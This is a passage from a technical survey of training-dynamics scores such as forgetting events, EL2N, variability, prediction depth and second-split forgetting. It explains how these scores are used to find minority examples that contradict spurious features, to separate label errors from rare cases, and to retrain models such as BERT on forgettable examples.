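| Epoch 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Epoch 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Epoch 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| First epoch learned | 1 | 2 | never | 4 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 1 | 0, ranked as infinite | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
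| Variability | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| EL2N | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Cumulative loss | 0.75 | 3.43 | 11.74 | 5.51 |

Example A is easy to learn and ranks last on every score, but the ranking of the other three depends on the score. A method that selects the two highest-ranked examples would take B and C if it counted forgetting events, B and D if it used variability, and C and D if it used any of the remaining scores (with low confidence counting as difficult).

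Examples B and D show that forgetting differs from variability. B's probability stays near 0.5 but crosses it three times, so the model forgets B once even though B is only half as variable as D. The model learns D late and then keeps classifying it correctly, so D is highly variable but not forgettable.

A minority example could also plausibly follow D's trajectory. A network that begins by relying on the background would give a gull in a forest a low probability of being a waterbird, and that probability would rise as the network learned or memorised the image. A count of forgetting events would miss this gull. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem covers only the start of training, so it more directly supports scores based on early losses.

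C could be a minority example that the network never fits, or it could equally be mislabelled. None of the scores can distinguish the two cases.

### How much networks forget

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events on MNIST, permuted MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and permuted MNIST contains the same images with their pixels rearranged in one fixed random order. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small colour training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The researchers used a small convolutional network for MNIST and permuted MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and reached a test error of 3.99%, which was competitive at the time.

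An example is unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards. Harder datasets had a smaller share of such examples. On MNIST, 91.7% of the training set was unforgettable in all five runs with different random seeds, compared with 75.3% on permuted MNIST, 31.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.6% on CIFAR-100.

The forgetting counts on CIFAR-10 were stable. The average correlation was 0.89 between single runs with different seeds and 0.98 between the totals of two sets of five runs. To check whether random fluctuations alone could produce forgetting, Toneva and colleagues made a copy of the network and applied shuffled versions of the original's weight updates to it. The copy forgot no example more than twice, and it forgot most examples less than once on average.

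Forgetting is related to late learning but distinct from it. The rank correlation between the number of forgetting events and when the network first learned an example was 0.56. Many forgettable examples were learned within the first three or four presentations, as B was. When the network forgot, its errors on frequently forgotten examples tended to be large, so the counts do not just reflect examples that stay close to the decision boundary.

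Unforgettable photographs tend to show an obvious object, such as an aeroplane in a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones have unusual features or confusing backgrounds. After the researchers replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, none of the mislabelled images was unforgettable, and they were among the most forgotten. The 36 most forgotten images in CIFAR-100 all appear in the dataset more than once under different labels.

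Toneva and colleagues then removed examples in order of forgetting, starting with the unforgettable ones, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the rest. They could discard 30% of CIFAR-10 and still get accuracy comparable to training on the full dataset. Discarding 35% lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Accuracy fell quickly when they discarded examples at random. In similar experiments, they could remove 80% of MNIST, 50% of permuted MNIST and about 8% of CIFAR-100.

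In another experiment, they removed 5,000 examples at a time from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy fell more when the removed examples were more forgettable, except at the most forgettable end of the ranking, where it fell less again. They suspected that some of the most forgotten images were outliers or had wrong labels, and that these harmed the network.

Another result is relevant to methods that train a second time on forgettable examples. The researchers took 5,000 unforgettable and 5,000 forgettable images from CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the two sets in turn, for 20 epochs each. While the network trained on the forgettable images, its accuracy on the unforgettable ones hardly fell. While it trained on the unforgettable images, its accuracy on the forgettable ones fell much more. Forgettable examples appear to contain most of what the network needs to classify unforgettable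 ones, but the reverse is not true.

These experiments measured average accuracy on ordinary test data. They show that forgetting counts are repeatable and that many easy examples are redundant, but Toneva and colleagues did not test whether forgettable examples contradict a spurious feature, or whether removing the others makes a network more robust.

### EL2N and the agreement between scores

A forgetting count requires a long training run, because it accumulates slowly. Paul and colleagues looked for a score that would work after a few epochs. They started by asking how far the removal of one example from a weight update could change the progress of any other example. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on example $j$, the change in the rate at which the other example's loss falls is at most

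$$c\,\lVert g_j \rVert,$$

where $c$ does not depend on $j$. An example with a small gradient can therefore have little influence at that moment. An example with a large gradient may have a lot, but the bound does not guarantee it, since large gradients can cancel each other out.

The gradient is a sum over the labels $k$,

$$g_j = \sum_k (p_{j,k} - y_{j,k})\,\nabla f_k(x_j),$$

where $f_k$ is the network's raw output for label $k$. If the vectors $\nabla f_k(x_j)$ are roughly at right angles to each other and of similar length for all examples, the length of $g_j$ is proportional to the length of $\mathbf{p}_j - \mathbf{y}_j$. That length is the EL2N score, which needs only the model's predictions and no separate gradient for each example.

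Paul and colleagues computed EL2N scores for the CIFAR-10 training set after 20 of 200 epochs and discarded the lowest-scoring half. A new network trained on the other half was as accurate as one trained on the full set. On CIFAR-100, they could discard about a quarter of the examples with little or no loss of accuracy. EL2N after 20 epochs and forgetting counts after 200 had the highest rank correlation among the pairs of scores they compared. Kirsch reproduced the EL2N result and again found a strong correlation with forgetting.

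The agreement has a partial explanation. Every forgetting event requires a wrong prediction, and a wrong prediction means that the correct label has a probability of at most 0.5 and a loss of at least $\log 2$. Therefore

$$F_i \le \frac{\text{CL}_i}{\log 2}$$

Paul and colleagues give a similar argument for the sum of the errors over training. A frequently forgotten example must have a high cumulative loss, but an example with a high cumulative loss need not be forgotten often. Example D, for instance, has a bound of almost 8 and was never forgotten.

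Paul and colleagues found no apparent correlation between EL2N and published memorisation values for 1,015 CIFAR-100 images. Memorisation values measure how much a model's confidence in an example's label depends on having that example in the training set. Even a high correlation over a whole dataset does not ensure that two scores agree on minority examples, because these may be only a tiny part of the ranking.

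The number of runs needed for a reliable score depends on how much of the training run the score uses. EL2N from a single run worked noticeably worse than an average over ten, whereas forgetting counts, which use all of training, were similar between single runs. For confidence and variability, Swayamdipta and colleagues report average correlations of at least 0.75 between five runs on WinoGrande, a dataset of commonsense questions. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared many scores and found that they are noisy in individual runs and mostly reflect a single notion of difficulty, though some examples are so sensitive to the architecture that a few of them are enough to identify it. Practitioners who want to act on individual examples, rather than on a large part of the ranking, should average over several runs.

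### How often to check and when to stop

Checking less often can miss forgetting events. If the log for example B contained only epochs 2, 4 and 6, its probabilities would be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and B would count as unforgettable. $T$ checks can record at most $T/2$ forgetting events. With one check per epoch, that is 100 in a run of 200 epochs but only two in the five epochs for which Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on MNLI. In such short runs, probability-based scores distinguish more finely between examples than forgetting counts do, unless examples are checked more than once an epoch.

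The first check also comes late on a large dataset. With 32 examples per mini-batch, one epoch of MNLI takes about 12,270 updates. By then, a strong pretrained model has learned most of the examples. Checks within the first epoch could show which ones it learned first. Swayamdipta and colleagues advise ignoring the first few steps when checking this often, because training has not yet stabilised.

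The network needs some training before examples are scored, as the history of a score related to EL2N shows. In the 2021 version of their paper, Paul and colleagues reported that this score, the length of the gradient, could identify important examples before any training. Kirsch could not reproduce the result and found a software bug that loaded the most recent saved network instead of the one at step zero. Without the bug, selecting examples by scores from untrained networks was no better than selecting them at random, and the scores mostly reflected the overall magnitude of the pixel values. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

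A score that uses only one check has the opposite problem when training runs too long. After epoch 6, examples A and D both have a probability of 0.9, so EL2N cannot distinguish the one the model learned at once from the one it learned late. Scores that cover the whole run retain the difference, but the two examples' average confidence gets closer with each additional epoch after the model has fitted both.

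The early part of a training run is often enough to score examples. On CIFAR-10, Toneva and colleagues found that the ranking of examples by forgetting after 25 epochs matched the ranking after 200 reasonably well, and that the ranking was very stable from epoch 75. Swayamdipta and colleagues report that variability in a shortened run correlates highly with variability in a run continued to convergence.

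### How strongly to regularise

A useful scoring model learns the spurious feature but does not too quickly memorise the minority examples that contradict it. Regularisation, such as weight decay, can slow this memorisation and so keep the losses of minority examples high for longer. If the regularisation is too strong, the model also fails to learn many majority examples, which then get high scores too. Just Train Twice, a reweighting method covered later, uses heavy regularisation in its first model to slow memorisation.

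There is little direct evidence on how strong regularisation should be. Paul and colleagues averaged EL2N over nine CIFAR-10 runs that combined three learning rates with three levels of weight decay, from 0.0001 to 0.001. The averaged scores worked as well for choosing which examples to discard as scores from nine runs with the best settings, and the same was true on two other datasets. Practitioners can therefore reuse the runs from an ordinary hyperparameter search. But the test measured average accuracy, and the settings may matter more for finding minority examples. Barsbey and colleagues found that high learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features, which suggests that high rates could also make minority examples harder to detect.

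### How large the scoring model should be

On images, a smaller scoring model often works as well as a larger one. Toneva and colleagues found that a simple convolutional network identified largely the same unforgettable examples as a ResNet-18. When they used the ResNet-18's ranking to remove 30% of the training data for a WideResNet, which takes four times as long to train, the WideResNet's accuracy stayed near its best. Paul and colleagues got the same accuracy whether the EL2N scores came from the architecture they were training or a different one.

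In *FTFT*, Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023) examined the question for language models and found a lower limit. They computed variability on MNLI with scoring models of different sizes, selected the third of the examples with the highest variability, and fine-tuned DeBERTaV3-Large (304 million parameters) on these alone. They tested it on AdversarialNLI, a challenge set that people wrote in three rounds to exploit the weaknesses of existing models. The table gives the unweighted average of the three rounds and the share of examples that each scoring model places outside both the half with the highest variability and the half with the lowest confidence.

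| Scoring model | Parameters (millions) | Its own accuracy on MNLI | Share of easy examples | Final model on MNLI | Final model on AdversarialNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard training) | – | – | – | 91.2% | 49.0% |
| TinyBERT | 4.4 | 67.3% | 20% | 89.3% | 36.8% |
| ELECTRA-Small | 14 | 82.1% | 36% | 90.8% | 42.6% |
| DeBERTaV3-Small | 44 | 87.8% | 46% | 90.8% | 49.3% |
| ELECTRA-Base | 110 | 88.5% | 47% | 90.3% | 50.3% |
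| BERT-Large | 345 | 86.3% | 47% | 89.4% | 51.8% |
| DeBERTaV3-Large | 304 | 91.2% | not reported | 90.9% | 49.0% |

DeBERTaV3-Small worked as well for scoring examples as the final model's architecture, with about a seventh of the training compute. Models of different sizes selected almost as many of the same examples as two runs of the same model did. BERT-Large gave the best result, although it is less accurate on MNLI than DeBERTaV3-Small. But using either of the two weakest scoring models made the final model much worse on the challenge set, while its accuracy on MNLI barely changed.

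The trajectories in the worked example help explain the failure. A strong scoring model learns easy examples within the first epoch, as with A, and difficult ones gradually, as with D, so the difficult examples have high variability. A weak model takes several epochs to learn even the easy examples, so these now look like D and have high variability instead. It never learns the difficult ones, which look like C. Du and colleagues confirmed this pattern by tracking the 10% of examples with the lowest confidence. The probabilities for these examples stayed close to zero throughout training with TinyBERT and ELECTRA-Small, while the stronger models gradually learned them.

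Only variability has this problem. Ranking by forgetting events puts never-learned examples at the top, so it would still select the difficult ones. This could explain how *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* was able to use weak scoring models.

Du and colleagues suggest using the share of easy examples to check the scoring model before training the final one. When both thresholds are 50%, this share equals the overlap between the low-confidence half and the high-variability half, so it cannot exceed 50%. On MNLI, the share clearly separates weak scoring models from stronger ones. On a dataset of hateful Reddit posts, the share was about 42% for weak models and 45% to 47% for stronger ones, a difference too small for a fixed cut-off to be reliable.

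These experiments are better evidence that one scoring model can replace another than that the selection makes models robust. Du and colleagues count a transfer as successful if the final model does at least about as well on the challenge set as a model trained in the standard way, and several of the gains are within the variation between runs. Their full method, FTFT, combines a small scoring model with early stopping. It uses about 52% as much compute as standard training on MNLI and 78% to 108% as much on the Reddit data. But they chose the stopping point using development data from the challenge set, which a practitioner facing an unknown spurious feature would not have.

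Another way to save computation is to score only part of the data. In *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a random 10% to 25% of several large image datasets and scored those images. They estimated the score of each remaining image from the most similar scored images, using either a weighted average or a small neural network. Discarding data by the estimated scores led to slightly lower accuracy than using the original scores, but took much less time.

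This shortcut is risky for debiasing. A random fifth of Waterbirds would contain only about 11 of the 56 waterbirds on land. If the model represents images mainly by their backgrounds, the images most similar to the other 45 would be landbirds on land, and the weighted average would give these minority examples the low scores of the majority.

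## Finding the superficial feature and ruling out label errors and rare cases

An example can have a high difficulty score for at least three reasons. It may contradict a spurious feature, its label may be wrong, or it may be a valid case of a kind that is rare in the training data. Among photographs of birds, these could be a gull in a forest, a sparrow labelled "waterbird", and a gull seen from directly below. Each calls for a different action:

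- Give minority examples more weight, or train on them a second time. They are the evidence that the background does not determine the label, and removing them makes the correlation stronger.
- Correct or remove mislabelled examples. Giving them more weight pushes the network to memorise errors.
- Keep rare examples, and collect more like them if possible. Without them, the network has nothing from which to learn that kind of case.

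Label errors are especially hard to tell apart from minority examples. If an annotator marks a landbird on land as a waterbird, its background conflicts with its label, just as it does for a real waterbird on land. Suppose annotators mislabelled 1% of the Waterbirds training images at random. About 35 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would then join the 56 real waterbirds on land, and a method that gave this group more weight would give almost 40% of the extra weight to errors. The opposite error, a waterbird on land labelled "landbird", is hard to notice because the label matches the background. The network would probably learn it early, and the example would get a low score.

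### Comparing easy and difficult examples with the same label

The spurious feature is easiest to see within a single label, because all the examples then share the core feature.

1. For each label, take the examples that the scoring model learned first and those that it learned last or forgot most often.
2. Look for properties that are common in one set and rare in the other. With text, this can be a count of words. With images, somebody has to look at them.
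3. Check whether the pattern reverses between labels. Blurred photographs are difficult whatever they show, but forests should be common among easy landbirds and difficult waterbirds.
4. Remove the candidate feature, or break its correlation with the label, and measure what changes.

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found a reversal of this kind in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They trained a ResNet-9 to tell horses from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, then continued training it on other images of the same two classes. The images it forgot earliest included aeroplanes with green backgrounds and horses with blue ones, which suggests that it had relied on the background. They show example images but no counts, so it is unclear how strong the pattern is. The next section covers comparisons for text that count word overlap and negation among forgettable examples.

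The comparison only suggests a candidate feature, which the fourth step tests. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, ran such a test on photographs from NICO++, which sorts images by context. They trained a ResNet-18 on cows and birds, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the birds on water. The model reached 97.2% accuracy on the training images but only 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds swapped. After they balanced the training set so that each animal appeared equally often on each background, accuracy on the swapped images rose to 80.2%. The background therefore explains much, but not all, of the failure.

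Balancing requires enough examples of every combination of feature and label. Blanking out the feature at test time is simpler, but the altered images may cause the network to make errors merely because they look unfamiliar. A fair test would therefore also blank out a region of similar size that should not matter.

### Harmful and harmless spurious features

Some candidates are real correlations that the network ignores. Murali and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if breaking its correlation with the label makes the task harder for the model, and benign otherwise. If $\Psi$ is the difficulty of predicting the label, the feature is harmful when

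$$\Psi_{\text{correlation intact}} < \Psi_{\text{correlation broken}}$$

The definition depends on the model as well as the data. For example, suppose even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits have one in the bottom right. A network that takes account of position can use the patch to tell them apart, but one that ignores where each piece of the image came from cannot.

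To measure difficulty, Murali and colleagues use prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its prediction for an example settles. At each layer, they find the 29 training examples whose internal representations are most similar to that of the example, and let their labels vote. If $f^k(x)$ is the result of the vote at layer $k$, then

$$\text{PD}(x) = \min\{k : f^k(x) = f^i(x) \text{ for all } i > k\}$$

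An example that the network can classify from a patch of colour might settle at layer 1, while one that requires recognising an animal might settle much later.

They tested the distinction with stacked pairs of images, as Shah and colleagues had done to demonstrate simplicity bias. The bottom image was the core feature, and the top image was a spurious feature that always agreed with the label in training. They then blanked out the top half and measured a ResNet-18's accuracy on the bottom half. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters. Each task has two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

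| Spurious half (mean depth) | Core half (mean depth) | Accuracy from the core half alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.0% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.3% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.8% |

When the spurious half was harder than the core half, the network ignored it, even though the spurious half predicted the label perfectly. The network learned almost nothing except the spurious half when that half was clearly easier. In the last row, where the two depths are close, the result varied widely between the four runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A large gap in prediction depth therefore seems necessary to predict which feature the network will use.

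### Using prediction depth to find the feature

A harmful feature should show up in the distribution of depths, with many examples settling in the network's first few layers even though the task ought to need more. Murali and colleagues put a white patch on the characters in KMNIST, in a different place for each of the ten classes. The mean depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. The network trained with the patch scored about 8% on the original characters, no better than guessing.

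The same sign appeared in two chest X-ray datasets, where the images of sick and healthy patients came entirely or mostly from different sources. The networks' predictions settled largely in the first four of 121 layers. Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, highlighted areas outside the lungs, although pneumonia and Covid-19 mainly affect the lungs.

The collapsed-lung task, in which the shortcut is the chest drain, was a harder case. The early peaks were smaller, and Grad-CAM highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks. Murali and colleagues confirmed that the model relied on drains by testing sick patients with and without them separately, against the same healthy patients. The AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without.

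The peaks at layers 4 and 40 were present after the first epoch and hardly changed afterwards, while examples that needed more layers took longer to settle. This agrees with the idea that networks learn easy features early, and it lets a practitioner look for the peaks before training finishes. Ordinary accuracy curves did not reveal the problem.

An early peak does not prove that a feature is spurious, because some core features are also easy to learn. Handwritten digits have a mean depth of only 2.2 with no shortcut present, so someone must judge how hard the task should be. The researchers also already knew about the main shortcuts, because they had either inserted them or read about them in earlier studies. Recognising an unknown feature from highlighted regions would be harder.

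### Separating label errors from rare cases

Maini and colleagues designed second-split forgetting time, which they used in the horse-and-aeroplane test, to separate two of the causes of difficulty.

1. Divide the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it classifies every example in it correctly.
3. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
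4. After each epoch, check its predictions on the first half, and record when it forgets each example for good.

If $\hat y_{i,s}$ is the network's prediction for example $i$ after $s$ epochs on the second half, the forgetting time is

$$\text{SSFT}_i = \min\{t : \hat y_{i,s} \neq y_i \text{ for all } s \geq t\}$$

This differs from counting forgetting events because the network is never trained on the example again, so it cannot relearn it. Repeating the procedure with the halves swapped scores the second half as well.

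The method works because the second half contains different evidence about each kind of example. Suppose the first half includes a cat labelled "dog". The second half has many correctly labelled cats, and learning from them pushes the prediction back towards "cat". A rare example has few or no close relatives in the second half, so nothing pushes its prediction in a particular direction. Maini and colleagues analyse this in a linear model with more weights than examples. Leaving out small constants, the margins after training on the second half are

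$$\text{mislabelled: } \log T + \xi_m - k\mu^2 B, \qquad \text{rare: } \log T + \xi_r$$

Here $T$ is the length of the first stage of training, $\xi_m$ and $\xi_r$ are random noise, $k\mu^2$ is the strength of the features that the mislabelled example shares with its true class, and $B$ is the accumulated influence of members of that class in the second half. As $B$ grows, the margin of the mislabelled example becomes negative, while that of the rare example stays positive with high probability. After unlimited training, the network forgets the rare example too, and its prediction for it becomes close to a random guess.

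Experiments by Maini and colleagues broadly support using how quickly a network forgets an example to tell label errors from rare cases. They built a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, each made up of five subclasses ranging in size from 500 images to about 30. The network learned the rarer subclasses later, but rarity correlated little with how soon it forgot them. In another test, they combined MNIST with CIFAR-10 and added label errors to both. The network learned many correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images as slowly as mislabelled ones, but it forgot only the mislabelled ones quickly. The method also found label errors in text. When they fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the sentences it forgot first included "Lacks depth" with the label "positive".

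They then gave 10% of the images in five datasets wrong labels and measured how well each score identified these images. Here, the AUC is the probability that a random mislabelled image ranks as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. In the table, learning time is the epoch from which the network always classifies an example correctly, and the last column combines the ranks for learning time and second-split forgetting time.

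| Dataset | Learning time | Forgetting events | Confidence | Correctness | Second-split forgetting time | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.580 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.377 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.386 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

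In Maini and colleagues' figures, second-split forgetting time beats the alternatives only on Imagenette, although they describe it as better on every dataset. On the other datasets, either confidence or correctness did slightly better, and neither needs a second stage of training. The combined score was the best or joint best on every dataset. Forgetting events did worst, with values below 0.5 on three datasets, so the network forgot mislabelled images less often than correctly labelled ones. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network learned the mislabelled images so late that it had little time to forget them. Toneva and colleagues had found mislabelled images among the most forgotten, but they trained for longer and ranked never-learned examples at the top.

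The stronger argument for second-split forgetting is that removing the examples it picks out does less harm than removing those learned late. When Maini and colleagues removed the latest-learned images from the original CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell more than when they removed images at random, because many of the late-learned images were rare and useful. Removing the images that the network forgot first did less harm than random removal, and it improved accuracy when the data contained label errors.

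However, using this method to remove examples automatically could delete the ones that debiasing needs. A network that relies on the background will probably forget a waterbird on land quickly, because the second half contains many landbirds on land, which push its prediction towards "landbird". The aeroplanes on green backgrounds were among the first examples that the network forgot, even though their labels were correct. An early forgetting time can therefore mean either a wrong label or a minority example.

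An appendix to *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* reports the opposite failure in artificial data, where the network forgot mislabelled examples from rare subgroups about as slowly as correctly labelled rare examples. The network also forgets almost nothing if the second-stage learning rate is very small, and training can diverge if it is very large. With suitable rates, forgetting scores were more stable across random seeds than learning times (a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.52). They also still identified label errors with the Adam optimiser, which made the learning times of correct and mislabelled images hard to distinguish.

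### Matching loss curves with known examples

A practitioner can put examples of known types into the training set and look for other examples that the network learns in the same way, instead of designing a score for each cause. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) call these known examples probes. They used 250 training images for each type. They took typical and atypical images from the two ends of an existing difficulty ranking, and made the other types by assigning random labels, adding noise to images, or replacing images with pure noise.

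They recorded the loss of every image after each epoch, which gives each image a loss curve. For a new image with curve $s_i$, they found the 20 probe curves closest to it and used the share of each type $m$ among them as a probability:

$$p(m \mid s_i) = \frac{\text{number of the 20 nearest probes that have type } m}{20}$$

For example, if 14 of the 20 nearest probes had random labels, the image would have a 70% probability of being mislabelled. The whole curve, unlike a single score, distinguishes an image that the network learns slowly but steadily from one whose loss stays high and then falls suddenly.

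With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method identified the correct type for about 82% of held-out probes when there were four types. Adding two types with overlapping curves lowered accuracy to about 78%. However, these results come from artificial errors. Real annotators tend to confuse similar classes, and their mistakes may produce curves that differ from those of random labels.

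Siddiqui and colleagues also used the method to find minority examples in Waterbirds and CelebA. It did at least as well as the detection step of Just Train Twice, which selects the training examples that an early model gets wrong. But the probes were the complete validation sets with group labels, so someone had already identified the spurious feature and annotated hundreds or thousands of images for it. The method is therefore better suited to finding more minority examples once the feature is known than to discovering the feature. It also fails if two types of example have similar curves, as minority and mislabelled examples may.

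### Checks that use the trained model

Another way to find label errors is to look for examples whose internal representations are far from the rest of their class. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, added this check to Just Train Twice, so that the method would not give more weight to errors. Let $d$ be the difference between the model's representation of an example, taken just before the final layer, and the average representation of its labelled class. If $C$ is the covariance of the representations in that class, the squared distance of the example from the class is

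$$M^2 = d^\top C^{-1} d$$

The covariance makes a given distance count for less in directions where the class varies a lot. Chen and colleagues treated an example as an outlier if a distance that large would be very unlikely under a chi-squared distribution. They then removed the outliers from the set of misclassified examples that receives more weight.

They tested the method with BERT on FEVER and MNLI, with groups defined by the label and the presence of negation words, and averaged the results over five runs.

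| | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| With outliers taken out | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

The check improved only average accuracy on FEVER and only worst-group accuracy on MNLI. Chen and colleagues also read samples of 100 examples by hand. On FEVER, they found 24 annotation errors among the outliers and one among the other examples, and on MNLI they found 10 and 4. The filter finds errors, but most of the examples it removes have correct labels. The outliers were concentrated in the "supports" class of FEVER and the "entails" class of MNLI. FEVER's worst group, supported claims with a negation word, belongs to the "supports" class, so the filter may have removed some of the minority examples the method was meant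 to emphasise. A practitioner could read the outliers before excluding them, since there were only about 2,000 in each dataset.

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for minority examples after training has finished, when the loss is close to zero for nearly every example. Kumar's premise is that a network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but memorises minority examples individually, and that small changes to an image disrupt memorised predictions more easily. Kumar trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, blurred each training image and recorded whether the predicted label changed. It changed for about 70% of the images in both minority groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the majority is much larger, only 169 of the 462 images with changed predictions were minority examples.

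Kumar then split each class into images with changed and unchanged predictions, and retrained the network, sampling equally from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the sampling used true group labels. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell only from about 97% to 96%.

The method may also work for another reason. Blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the colours of the background, so a prediction that depended on the bird may switch to the label associated with the background. If so, the method needs a spurious feature that is coarser than the core feature. If the spurious feature were fine, such as a faint watermark, blurring would remove it and change the predictions for majority examples instead. Mislabelled images could also be sensitive to blurring, since the network has to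 memorise them too, but Kumar did not test this.

Kumar's results come from one dataset and one random seed, with no comparison to other detection methods under the same conditions. The baseline is also weak. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from standard training tuned with group labels, which is higher than Kumar's result after rebalancing.

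## Fine-tuning a second time on forgettable examples

The most direct way to use a difficulty ranking is to train a model in the standard way, then train it again on only the difficult examples. Yaghoobzadeh, Tachet and colleagues tried this on MNLI in *Robust Natural Language Inference Models with Example Forgetting* (2019). They counted an example as difficult if a scoring model forgot it at least once or never learned it. Their 2021 version, *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, extended the method to QQP and FEVER. The results below come from the 2021 version unless dated 2019.

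### The recipe

1. Train a small scoring model on the whole training set for five epochs, and log whether it classifies each example correctly.
2. Collect the forgettable examples, and sample from them so that each label has the same share as in the full training set.
3. Fine-tune BERT on the whole training set for three epochs. The learning rate is 0.00005 for MNLI and QQP, and 0.00002 for FEVER.
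4. Fine-tune the same BERT for three more epochs on the forgettable examples only, at a lower learning rate (0.00001 for MNLI and QQP, and 0.000005 for FEVER).

The scoring model is much simpler than BERT. The bag-of-words version starts from 300 numbers for each word and keeps the largest value in each position. This gives one vector $p$ for the first sentence and another, $h$, for the second. A small classifier then predicts the label from

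$$[\,p,\; h,\; |p-h|,\; p \odot h\,],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors position by position. Word order has no effect on $p$ or $h$. The alternative is a BiLSTM, a network that reads each sentence in both directions before taking the largest values, so it can use some word order.

The table gives the number of forgettable examples that each model produced on MNLI in the 2019 version.

| Scoring model | Parameters | Accuracy on MNLI | Forgettable examples | After balancing the labels |
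|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.56 million | 64.0% | 100,345 (26%) | 63,390 |
| BiLSTM | 2 million | 69.6% | 76,270 (19%) | 46,740 |
| BERT | 110 million | 84.5% | 32,387 (8%) | 17,748 |

The method adds a moderate amount of computation. On four GPUs, an epoch of MNLI took 4 to 6 minutes for the small models and about 30 minutes for BERT. Standard training takes 90 minutes. Scoring added 20 to 30 minutes, and if BERT trained at the same speed, the second stage on the bag-of-words examples would add about 15 more.

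### What the forgettable examples contain

In MNLI as a whole, 31.5% of the contradictions contain a negation word, compared with only 9.9% of those among the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples. The model learned to associate negation with contradiction, so it quickly learned contradictions with a negation word and had more trouble with the rest. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues made a similar comparison for word overlap, and the forgettable examples again tended to go against the correlation.

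A low share of negation among difficult contradictions shows that the selection leaves out majority examples, but not that it includes the clearest minority examples, such as entailments with a negation word. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, provide evidence of the latter for another weak model, a TinyBERT with 4 million parameters. They read 1,000 MNLI training examples that the model got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation word in the second sentence, and "entails" for another 51%, most with at least five words shared between the two sentences. The model's confident errors were thus largely examples where one of the two known spurious features, negation or word overlap, points to the wrong label.

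### Results

On HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, the second stage raised BERT's accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. HANS scores vary a lot between runs, but the gain is larger than this variation. In another set of runs by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, standard training scored 63.1% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

The 2019 version reported a gain twice as large, from 58.3% to 74.0%. The 74.0% was the best of three runs, which had a mean of 73.7% and a standard deviation of 0.5. Most of the difference between the two versions' gains comes from the lower starting point in 2019.

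Extra training on random examples does not produce the same gain. In the 2019 experiments, a second stage on 46,740 random examples gave 60.9% accuracy on HANS, compared with 74.0% for the same number of BiLSTM forgettable examples. The random examples left accuracy on MNLI almost unchanged at 84.4%, while the forgettable ones lowered it to 82.5%.

Selecting the examples with the highest final loss also worked less well than selecting forgettable ones, on both MNLI and HANS. Ranking by loss requires choosing how many examples to keep, and the best number depends on the challenge set. Forgetting provides a natural cut-off, though the number of examples it selects still depends on how long the scoring model trains and how often it is checked.

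The next table shows results on the other two tasks for four language models, each fine-tuned a second time on the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples. Each cell gives accuracy before and after this second stage. XLNet is a language model from 2019.
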